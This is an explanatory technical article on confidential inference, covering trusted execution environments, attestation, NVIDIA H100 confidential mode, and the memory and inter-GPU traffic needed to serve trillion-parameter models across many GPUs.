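# Confidential inference across many GPUs: running models too large for one trusted device

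## What is confidential inference, and who is kept out?

Confidential inference runs an AI model on somebody else's computers without letting their operator read the inputs, the outputs, or the model itself. Inference means using a trained model to answer requests. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a copy of the weights is in effect a copy of the model. Ordinary encryption protects data on a network or a disk, but the processor normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Confidential computing is the wider field of protecting data during computation, when it is "in use". *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the standard definition, which requires the computation to happen in a hardware-based trusted execution environment that an outsider can check.

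### A hospital, a model owner and a cloud provider

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise a patient's record. One company owns the model, and a cloud provider runs it on its own servers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, calls these three parties the data owner, the model owner and the service provider. During inference, the record, the weights and the answer must all be unencrypted in some machine's memory at some point. In ordinary hosting, quite a few people could read them there. In the table below, a hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones.

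| Place | Who can read the record and the answer | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Network between hospital and cloud | Nobody in between, if the connection uses TLS, the usual web encryption | The weights do not travel here |
| The cloud's front end, where TLS ends | The cloud provider | The weights do not travel here |
| Disk | The cloud provider, if the service keeps logs | Anyone with the files and their key |
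| CPU memory | The host operating system, the hypervisor and their administrators | The same |
| GPU memory and the link to it | The same, plus anyone who taps the link | The same |

The model owner joins the middle column whenever its own staff run the serving software.

Contracts and access rules can shorten this list. Amazon's Bedrock service hosts other companies' models in accounts that the model owners cannot enter, so they see no customer prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. That rule does not keep out AWS itself. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as of November 2026, AWS keeps prompts and answers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may have people review them, unless the customer qualifies for an exemption. The model's owner does not receive them. The June 2026 version of that document described a setting, compulsory for certain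 models, that allowed Bedrock to share the data with model owners. AWS may well follow all of these rules, but the hospital cannot check that from outside, and AWS can change them.

Homomorphic encryption is another way to keep data from the operator, since it lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, report that it can add an overhead of up to 10,000 times compared with plain computation, and that even small image classifiers take minutes to run. Homomorphic encryption also does not prove that the operator ran the right program. Hardware isolation is therefore the practical option for large language models.

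### The protected environment and how to check it

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, or alter without being detected. The Consortium asks for some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data in use, or change the running code.

TEEs come in two main sizes. An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, protects part of a program, though many writers use the word loosely for any TEE. A confidential VM, as in Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Each confidential VM has its own temporary key, and a circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way out to memory and decrypts it on its way back, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues) describes. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models in both TDX and SGX and found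 that TDX accepts ordinary Linux software with little extra work, whereas SGX applications typically need a special compatibility layer. But TDX users have to trust an entire operating system and its services.

Everything that one has to trust in this way is called the trusted computing base. A failure in any of these components would break the protection, so a shorter list is better. In its *Security Model*, the model developer Cohere lists the components for its encrypted hosting service: the CPU and GPU with their firmware, Intel's attestation service, the pipeline that builds the software, the software inside the confidential VM, and the customer's own computer. Cohere excludes itself, the cloud provider, the load balancer and the network.

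Attestation lets the hospital check that these protections are switched on. While the machine starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of each piece of firmware and software it loads. The chip then signs a report of these measurements with a key that the manufacturer anchored in the silicon, and a remote party compares the report with the values it expects. Under the definition in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a deployment that skips this step does not count as confidential computing, even on the right chips with memory encryption turned on. This is a sound requirement because an operator can quietly downgrade the machine if nobody checks it before handing over data. However, measurements mostly describe the state at launch, so they don't change if an attacker breaks into the software an hour later.

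### One request, from start-up to answer

Before any patient record arrives, the model owner encrypts the weights, stores the key in a key-management service, and writes a policy stating which hardware and software may receive the key. The steps up to the key's release follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The hospital's steps follow Cohere's *Remote Attestation*.

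1. The cloud provider starts a confidential VM from the agreed software image and attaches a GPU in confidential mode, a setting that blocks outside access to the GPU's memory and protects traffic leaving the chip. The platform measures what it loads.
2. A verifier sends the VM a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. Software in the VM collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU, tied to that nonce, so that nobody can replay a good report from last week.
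3. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values. It refuses unexpected firmware, a changed image, a disabled security feature or a GPU in the wrong state.
4. The key service encrypts the key for the weights so that only this VM can open it. The VM fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in protected memory and loads the model.
5. The hospital's software requests evidence too, together with a public encryption key whose private half the VM generated and never lets out. If the evidence passes, the software encrypts the record to that key.
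6. The load balancer forwards a message it cannot read. The VM decrypts the record, the model produces its summary, and the VM encrypts the summary before it leaves.

Cohere's design puts the public key the hospital encrypts with inside the report that the hardware signs. If the key arrived separately, a dishonest host could forward a genuine VM's report, substitute its own key, and read everything the hospital sent.

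### What the protection covers

Designers of these systems assume that the attacker may control the host operating system, the hypervisor and the boot firmware, and may be an administrator or another customer on the same machine. Gu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can watch and alter traffic between CPU and GPU, install different GPU firmware, and move a GPU from one VM to another. None of this should reveal the record or the weights. The Consortium aims only to make such attacks no longer "economically or logically viable", and concedes that a nation state may judge viability differently.

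Confidential inference does not protect against denial of service, since whoever runs a machine can always switch it off, or against invasive attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe the wiring inside. Sources disagree about simpler physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, count "basic physical attacks" as covered, for example by a device that taps the memory bus or the link to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack, without qualification, among the things confidential computing does not stop. It is safer to assume that physical attacks are not covered. Side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or shared caches, also remain a risk, and an observer can still see when a request arrives and how large it is.

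A TEE also doesn't protect against the software inside it. If the inference server has a bug that exposes data, or writes every prompt to an outside log, the data will leak even though the hardware is working as designed. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concluded that confidential computing "is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system".

The medical case brings out one more limit. The Consortium writes that TEEs allow a user to trust the results of a computation, but this means only that nobody tampered with it. A model that misreads a scan will misread it just as badly inside a TEE, and isolation does nothing to stop a harmful answer either. AWS built a demonstration close to the hospital example, in which Google's medical model MedGemma 4B runs in an enclave and the key for its weights goes only to an enclave that passes attestation. The accompanying text warns that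 nobody has validated the answers for clinical accuracy and that they must not guide patient care. (The demonstration also runs its enclave in debug mode so that readers can follow the logs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list exactly this among the mistakes that let an attacker watch what happens inside.)

### Two secrets, and who must check what

Hiding the user's data and hiding the model's weights are separate goals, and a system may aim for only one. NVIDIA describes the usual compromise as a choice between a hosted service, which protects the model owner because the weights never leave its control, and a freely downloadable model on the hospital's own servers, which protects the hospital. Confidential computing aims to protect both at once. If the model owner ships encrypted weights to a server in the hospital's basement, the hospital becomes the operator that the hardware has to keep out.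 Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may also want to prevent its own staff from accessing the weights directly.

The model owner and the hospital therefore need to check different things. The model owner must confirm that the program requesting the key is the one it approved, and that this program never copies the weights out of the TEE. The owner must also check where the key is stored. If it is in the cloud provider's own key service behind an access policy, the provider could in principle bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, in which case attestation gives little protection. The hospital must confirm that it is communicating with the real inference program, and that this program does not store or forward patient data.

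Pattern Labs and Anthropic disagree with NVIDIA about how deep the second check has to go. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say all parties should be able to audit the source code. They also want proof that the running program came from that source, ideally through a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the code and get an identical file. Otherwise, whoever compiles the code could add a back door. NVIDIA says the parties can agree on signed software, measurements, permitted network routes and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code, and keep source review or outside audits for high-stakes deployments. A company with proprietary serving software would find NVIDIA's approach easier to accept, but it assures the hospital only that the agreed program is running. The hospital still has to trust someone else's claim that the program is harmless, so the stricter approach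 seems better suited to patient records.

### Inside a GPU server

MedGemma 4B has about 4 billion parameters, few enough for AWS to run its demonstration on a CPU alone. Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to cover more hardware.

In a typical server, the CPU runs the confidential VM and sends work to the GPUs. A general-purpose link called PCIe connects it to each GPU. The threat model treats PCIe as untrusted, so data must be encrypted when it crosses the link. Each GPU's high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits next to the GPU chip in the same package. Weights and patient data are unencrypted in HBM while the GPU works on them. HBM is protected by blocking outside access and by a package that is hard to open without destroying it.

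The GPUs also exchange data with one another over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, which are joined by switch chips called NVSwitches. A standard NVIDIA Hopper server has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. When a model is spread across those GPUs, data computed from the patient's record constantly passes through the connections and switches. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave this traffic out of their design and treat the accelerator as a single device. This keeps the design simple but does not address how to protect a model that needs several devices.

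A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt together, so a long patient record requires a large amount of arithmetic at once. In the second, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model.

Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the earlier tokens at every step, the server stores intermediate results for each one, called keys and values, in the KV cache. The cache fills during prefill and grows by one entry with every token of the answer. It usually sits in HBM, which also has to hold the weights. The model computes the cache entries from the patient's record, so the cache needs the same protection as the record, wherever the server stores it.

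## Why does a frontier model need many GPUs?

For the largest models, the weights alone are too big for the HBM of any single GPU. A rough estimate of the memory a model needs has three terms:

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + KV cache + working space

The working space holds activations, which are the intermediate values of the current computation, as well as buffers for communication between devices.

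### The weights

Each parameter is one number. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, a common precision for training, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB. Developers can shrink it by quantization, or storing each number less precisely, to 1,000 GB at 8 bits or 500 GB at 4 bits.

Real files are somewhat larger than this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes in a 4-bit format, according to its model card, so by this calculation it would take up 1,400 GB. Hyperstack, a cloud provider, downloaded the files and measured 1,561 GB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The files are larger because 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and developers usually keep some layers at higher precision.

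OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, so open-weight models are the best available guide. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and *LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka) listed no larger model as of late November 2026. NVIDIA gives 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 on October 29 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The last two columns below show the simple sum, regardless of the format the developer ships.

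| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
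| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

All five are mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 for each token, plus two that every token uses. Using so few experts per token greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the others.

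### The KV cache

In a standard design, the cache takes up:

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 covers the key and the value. The KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. The total is for one conversation, so a server handling 30 conversations at once needs 30 caches.

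Many recent models replace the separate heads with a single compressed vector per layer, a technique called multi-head latent attention (MLA). Kimi K2.6 uses MLA and stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At 16 bits per number, one token needs 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, which matches the 68.6 KiB Raschka gives for this architecture. A conversation that fills the model's maximum context of 262,144 tokens needs 18.4 GB.

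The model and one full-length conversation therefore need about 518 GB with 4-bit weights, or about 1,018 GB with 8-bit weights, before any working space. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a deployment recipe from the open-source inference engine, puts the practical requirement for the 4-bit version at about 640 GB. That leaves room for only a few very long conversations. The caches for 28 of them would take more memory than the 4-bit weights, although storing the caches at 8 bits, as the recipe does on newer GPUs, halves their size.

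Cache size varies a good deal between designs. Mistral Large 4 needs 80.75 KiB per token and accepts about a million tokens, so a single conversation of that length would take up 87 GB. Kimi K3 accepts the same length but needs only about 29 GB, because 24 of its 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The other layers keep a summary of fixed size.

### How much protected memory is there?

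Early SGX enclaves had about 128 MB of protected memory. A trillion-parameter model needs several thousand times that, even at 4 bits per parameter. A GPU in confidential mode has a much higher limit because it protects nearly all of its HBM. The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, has 80 GB. Its successor, the H200, has 141 GB, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre.

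Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured 183 GB of usable memory on the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The B300 has 288 GB, according to a vLLM (2026) post on serving DeepSeek models. The newer Rubin GPU has faster memory, but NVIDIA gives the same 288 GB capacity, so moving from the B300 to Rubin doesn't reduce the number of GPUs a model needs.

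The table below divides the size of the weights by these capacities and rounds up. It leaves out the cache and the working space.

| GPU | Memory per GPU | Memory in eight GPUs | GPUs for 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | GPUs for 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | GPUs for Kimi K3's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| B200 | 183 GB | 1,464 GB | 3 | 6 | 9 |
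| B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Actual deployments use more GPUs than the weights alone require. The *Kimi K3* guide for SGLang, another open-source engine, lists 32 H100s, 16 H200s, 16 B200s or 8 B300s for running Kimi K3. Some of the extra memory is for cache and working space. Engineers also tend to use whole eight-GPU servers and to choose a number of GPUs that divides the model's matrices evenly. Eight H200s could hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits with about 128 GB to spare, but the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* sets the minimum at 16 for a context of 128,000 tokens.

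Some models do not fit in one server. Kimi K3's files are about 100 GB too large for eight B200s. Qwen3.8-Max at 8 bits needs 2,400 GB for its weights, slightly more than eight B300s or eight Rubins can hold. NVIDIA serves it at that precision on a rack that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs over NVLink. The Rubin version of this rack, which NVIDIA lists as available, has 20.7 TB of HBM, enough for about 13 copies of Kimi K3. For confidential inference, going from one server to several matters as much as going from one GPU to several, because the data then also has to cross links between machines.

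Confidential mode takes up very little of this memory. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver reserves 700 MB on a B200 when it starts, about 0.4% of the usable memory, and that this amount does not grow with the workload. Across eight GPUs that is 5.6 GB, less than a third of the cache for one full-length Kimi K2.6 conversation. An operator setting the cache size close to the limit should allow for it, but it will rarely change how many GPUs a model needs.

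Operators use several GPUs for speed as well as capacity. During decode, a GPU rereads the weights it uses from HBM for every new token, or for every batch of tokens if it serves several users together. Eight GPUs that each read an eighth of the weights can finish sooner than one GPU that reads them all, so operators often split models that would fit on fewer devices. They can also keep some weights outside the GPU and stream them in when needed, but this is slower.

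### Four ways to split a model

A model's layers consist largely of matrix multiplications. Suppose one token reaches a layer as the vector (3, 1), and the layer's matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 5). The result is 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (4, 5) = (10, 8). Real vectors have thousands of entries, but even this small calculation can be split between two GPUs in several ways.

Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among GPUs. Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (4, 5). GPU 1 keeps the first row and computes 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3). GPU 2 keeps the second row and computes 1 × (4, 5) = (4, 5). The answer is the sum of these partial results, (10, 8), and both GPUs need it to continue. An operation called an all-reduce adds the partial results and gives every GPU the sum.

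The GPUs could instead divide W by columns. GPU 1 would compute the 10 and GPU 2 the 8, with nothing to add up, but each would need the whole input. Engineers combine the two methods by splitting one matrix by columns and the next by rows. Each GPU then already has the inputs it needs for the second matrix, so the two matrices need only one all-reduce. A typical layer has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each part ends with an all-reduce, so there are two per layer. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes all-reduces at the same two points in Kimi K3. For prefill, vLLM's developers replaced them with a more efficient series of exchanges, but the activations still have to move between GPUs.

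Tensor parallelism usually divides the KV cache too, by giving each GPU some of the heads. This does not work for MLA, which stores only one compressed vector per token. Each GPU then keeps a full copy of the cache, unless the engine divides it by position in the text, which vLLM offers as an option for Kimi K2.6. An 18.4 GB cache can therefore take up 18.4 GB on every GPU in the group, and each GPU then holds data about the hospital's entire prompt.

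Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a set of consecutive whole layers. GPU 1 would keep all of W, compute (10, 8), and send that vector to GPU 2, which holds the next layer. Traffic is very low because only one vector per token crosses each boundary between GPUs, in one direction. But a single request runs no faster, because the GPUs work on it in turn. Lambda, a cloud provider, runs Kimi K3 on two B200 servers by combining tensor parallelism across eight GPUs with pipeline parallelism.

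Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Suppose W is an expert on GPU 1, and GPU 2 holds another expert with the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). If the router picks the second expert for our token, GPU 1 sends (3, 1) to GPU 2, which computes (4, 2) and sends it back. Every layer that has experts needs one exchange to send the tokens out and another to collect the results. Engineers call this all-to-all communication because any GPU may have tokens for any other.

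Kimi K3 has 92 such layers, and it compresses each vector to 3,584 numbers before sending it to the experts. If the vectors travel at 16 bits and all 16 chosen experts are on other GPUs, one token generates about 10.6 MB of outgoing traffic, and a similar amount may return. Traffic is lower when some of the experts are on the token's own GPU or share another GPU.

Data parallelism copies the model and divides the requests. Both GPUs would hold W, with one working on our hospital's record and the other on a different customer's. The GPUs don't need to exchange data during inference. But every copy needs enough memory for the whole model, so data parallelism cannot make a large model fit. Operators use it to serve more people, or for the attention part of a model whose experts they distribute another way.

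In practice these methods overlap. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the inference company Umans' account of its own deployment, describes two servers with eight B200 GPUs each. Each server runs its own copy of the attention layers, split across its eight GPUs by tensor parallelism, while the experts are spread over all 16 GPUs. Processing a token therefore involves all-reduces within its own server and transfers to experts in the other. How much each method slows down in confidential mode depends on how often the GPUs communicate as well as how much data they send.

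### How much leaves each chip?

Tensor parallelism is the easiest case to calculate because every token follows the same pattern. A common all-reduce method arranges N GPUs in a ring and cuts the data into N equal pieces.

1. Each GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After N − 1 rounds, each GPU has the complete sum for one piece.
2. The GPUs pass the completed pieces around the ring. After another N − 1 rounds, every GPU has all of them.

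In each round, a GPU sends 1/N of the payload, which is the size of the vector (or batch of vectors) to be summed. Over both stages:

data sent by each GPU = 2(N − 1)/N × payload

For eight GPUs, the factor is 1.75, though other algorithms send different amounts. NVSwitch chips can reduce what each GPU has to send by copying one message to several GPUs at once, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this feature.

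In a model with about 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, a vector of 8,192 numbers represents each token between layers. At 16 bits per number, that vector takes up 16,384 bytes. Two all-reduces in each of 80 layers make 160 per token, so the total payload is 160 × 16,384 bytes, or about 2.6 MB. Each of the eight GPUs sends 1.75 times that, about 4.6 MB, and together they send about 37 MB for every token. A pipeline across the same eight GPUs would send about 0.1 MB in total.

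Suppose the patient's record is 10,000 tokens long, or about 40 KB of English text. During prefill, each GPU sends about 46 GB, roughly a million times the size of the record. If the engine processes the record in one pass, this traffic consists of 160 all-reduces of 164 MB each. Decode then requires 160 all-reduces of 16 KB each for every token of the summary. A 500-token summary adds about 2.3 GB per GPU.

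The weights mostly stay where the engine loaded them, so this traffic exposes the hospital's data more directly than the model owner's. With expert parallelism, however, an engine may balance the load by copying busy experts to other GPUs, which sends their weights across the links too.

The model computes all of these messages from the patient's record, although none contains the record as text, and there are far too many to treat as an occasional leak. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference, assume in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026) that someone with access to the host machine can read and change anything that leaves a chip. If so, a system that protected each GPU but not the links between them would give the operator a continuous stream of data derived from the record.

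## How does a single GPU become part of a trusted environment?

A confidential VM protects the hospital's record in CPU memory, but not on an ordinary GPU, which the host still controls. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU to address this. Researchers had already worked out two ways to do so, by changing the GPU or by changing the hardware around it.

### Two early designs

In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) proposed changing only the GPU. Their main concern was the driver, the host software that manages the GPU. The driver controls which program can use which page of GPU memory, so an attacker who controls the driver can map a victim's pages into their own program. Under Graviton, the driver still controls where data is placed, but it must send each request through the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives instructions from the host. The command processor records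 the owner of every 4 KB page and rejects any mapping that would give the page to another program. This record takes up 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory.

Graviton also divides the memory into three regions. The host can access the first, only the GPU's own engines can access the second, and the command processor stores its keys and records in the third. Each GPU proves its identity with a secret that the manufacturer burns into the chip. Graviton leaves the computing cores and the memory controller unchanged because the researchers trusted the memory inside the GPU package and so did not encrypt it.

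*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, which changes the CPU side and leaves the GPU unmodified. HIX moves the GPU driver out of the operating system into its own SGX enclave. New processor instructions tie the GPU to that enclave, and the CPU's memory-management hardware rejects other software's attempts to access the GPU. The PCIe root complex, which routes traffic between the CPU and its devices, freezes its settings so that the operating system can't redirect the traffic. This design would work with existing GPUs, but it does not stop an attacker who injects traffic into the PCIe link or physically reads the GPU's memory. It also rules out direct transfers between PCIe devices, which a model split across GPUs might need.

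Both teams had to emulate the hardware they proposed. Volos and colleagues measured overheads of 17% to 33%, and Jang and colleagues measured an average of 26.8%. But the teams used different benchmarks, and the GPU in the HIX tests had only 1.5 GB of memory, so these figures are weak evidence of the overhead for large language models.

The H100 resembles Graviton in most respects. Both have a secret in the chip, a protected memory region and encrypted traffic to the host, and both rely on the package to protect their memory. But the H100 handles the driver more like HIX does. The driver runs inside the confidential VM and is part of the trusted computing base, so an attacker who takes over the VM also gains control of the GPU.

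### The security engines inside an H100

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the H100 becomes part of a trusted environment. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting messages to the GPU, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not inspect the GPU's firmware, so parts of their account are inferences. They identified four kinds of component that perform most of the security functions.

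| Component | Main jobs in confidential mode | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware for the next processor | None listed |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Sets up the shared secret and carries out the driver's management commands | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory | 6 |
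| Copy engines | Move data into and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting it on the way | 32 |

The first three are small processors, separate from the cores that run the model. How they divide the work is not entirely clear. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP handles attestation and the switch to confidential mode, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 handles both. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to security, since users must trust both processors anyway.

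### From reset to ready

The operator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on a small chip attached to the GPU, and the change takes effect when the GPU next resets. Nertney (2023) explains in the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it, so the next customer cannot recover the previous customer's data. The firmware also sets up a firewall at this stage, before the VM loads its driver. Gu and colleagues describe the firewall after the key exchange, but Nertney's order makes more sense because otherwise the GPU would be setting up keys while the host could still reach its memory.

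Each processor starts only after an earlier one has checked its firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip begins the chain by checking the FSP's firmware, in addition to the FSP's own built-in check. The driver then places the GSP's firmware in unprotected system memory and sends the FSP its location, hash and signature. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware onto the GPU, verifies NVIDIA's signature and lets it run. That part loads and verifies the larger program that manages the GPU. The host can read these files, but if it alters them, the signature check fails.

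A valid signature shows only that NVIDIA issued the firmware, not that the firmware is free of security holes or that NVIDIA still considers that version safe. The VM must later use attestation to check the firmware version and whether confidential mode is on.

The driver and the GSP next set up a shared secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys. In the Diffie-Hellman exchange it uses, each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the public values.

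The driver and the GPU derive all their session keys from this master secret. Gu and colleagues count 44 keys. An H100 has eight logical copy engines, and each has a separate key for each direction of transfer at each of two software privilege levels, which makes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32. The GSP and SEC2 have six each, for jobs such as management commands, error reports and memory wiping. If the driver unloads, these keys disappear, and the GPU will not start a new session until it has reset and wiped itself. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to keep the driver loaded even when the GPU is idle. On an inference server, an accidental unload would require reloading the whole model.

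**The firewall.** A host normally controls a PCIe device through windows in the host's address space. For a GPU, one window leads to its registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings and status, and another leads to its memory. In confidential mode, the firewall hides most of the registers and blocks host access to the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that holds confidential code and data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, gives an example in which this region takes up 90% of the GPU's memory.

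To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the entire 16 MB register window of an H100 four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 fields (7.94%) returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 fields returned a non-zero value, 99.78% returned zero, and the rest gave errors. This is good evidence that the firewall hides nearly everything from a host that tries to read the registers. But the scan did not test what happens when the host writes to a register. NVIDIA also has not published what each of the 1,042 fields does, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

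Confidential mode also restricts the host's other ways into a GPU. Servers have a management controller that technicians can use remotely, even when the main operating system is down. According to Nertney, the H100 limits this controller to basic information about the card's health. It also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal something about the work in progress. A developer mode keeps the encryption on but re-enables the counters, so a verifier should check which mode the GPU is in.

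The restrictions also stop data from leaving unencrypted. Once a computing engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks it from using any memory outside that region. If a faulty or malicious program tries to write the patient's record to an unprotected area, the attempt triggers a memory fault. Data can leave only through a copy engine, which encrypts it first.

Before using the GPU, software in the VM checks a signed attestation report to confirm that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device in an acceptable state. NVIDIA gives each H100 a unique identity key during manufacturing and, according to Nertney, destroys all other copies of the private half. At each full reset, the GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report.

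The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because the driver supplies part of the chain and a compromised driver could substitute a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The attestation report has room for 64 measurements of components such as firmware and configuration settings. The verifier identifies the driver and firmware versions, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and compares them with the measurements. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

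NVIDIA issues the identities, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A successful check therefore means the GPU is in a state NVIDIA has approved. The hospital cannot inspect the closed firmware, so it must trust NVIDIA that the approved state is safe. An isolated site can run the verifier locally, but Nertney warns that its revocation information may then be out of date.

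### How a buffer reaches the GPU

Suppose the VM has decrypted the hospital's record and needs to send it to the GPU as a 40 KB buffer. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the data has to pass through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all access. The host can also tap the PCIe link.

1. Software in the VM encrypts the record with one of the copy engine's keys. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also produces an authentication tag, a short code that depends on both the key and the encrypted data.
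2. The VM copies the encrypted record and its tag into the bounce buffer. The host can read them there, but without the key it learns nothing about the text.
3. The GPU's copy engine fetches them over PCIe by direct memory access, in which a device reads system memory without the CPU's involvement.
4. The copy engine calculates the tag again with its own copy of the key. If anyone has changed even one bit on the way, the tags differ and the transfer fails.
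5. If the tags match, the copy engine places the decrypted record in the protected region, where the GPU's cores can work on it.

The answer returns by the same route, encrypted with a different key. The weights also take this route when the VM loads the model. Encrypting and copying everything takes time. A newer PCIe standard called TDISP is meant to save that time by letting the GPU access the VM's memory directly. The host can still see some details of the transfers, such as their timing.

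Nertney and *PipeLLM* (2024), a study of how to speed up this path, both describe it. Gu and colleagues could not observe the whole path for ordinary application data because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, is partly closed-source. They saw CUDA obtain the copy engines' keys, as expected if it uses this path. They also recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP, which used the same sequence of encryption, shared memory and decryption. The evidence for the general design is strong, although outsiders cannot confirm every detail of how CUDA uses it.

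### Why old messages do not work twice

Encryption and tags alone would not prevent a replay attack, in which the host records a valid message and sends it again later. The host could, for example, resend an old batch of input in place of a new one without decrypting it.

AES-GCM prevents this with another input, a 96-bit number called an initialization vector (IV). The VM and the GPU each keep a counter for the IV and increase it after every message. The receiver always uses its own counter and ignores any value sent with the message. Suppose the host records message 7 and sends it again when the GPU expects message 8. The GPU checks the tag using 8, but the VM created it using 7, so the check fails. The check also fails if the host withholds message 7 and delivers message 8 early.

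The counter also makes two encrypted copies of the same record look completely different, so the host cannot tell when the hospital sends a record twice. This depends on never using the same key and IV for two messages, because reuse would weaken the encryption. A 96-bit counter allows about 8 × 10²⁸ values, and NVIDIA's software replaces the key when the values run out. Several channels can share a copy engine's keys while keeping separate counters, so the system must also ensure that two channels never use the same value with the same key.

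### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. Nertney states this and adds that the computing engines run unencrypted code on unencrypted data. Gu and colleagues also found that only access control protects this memory.

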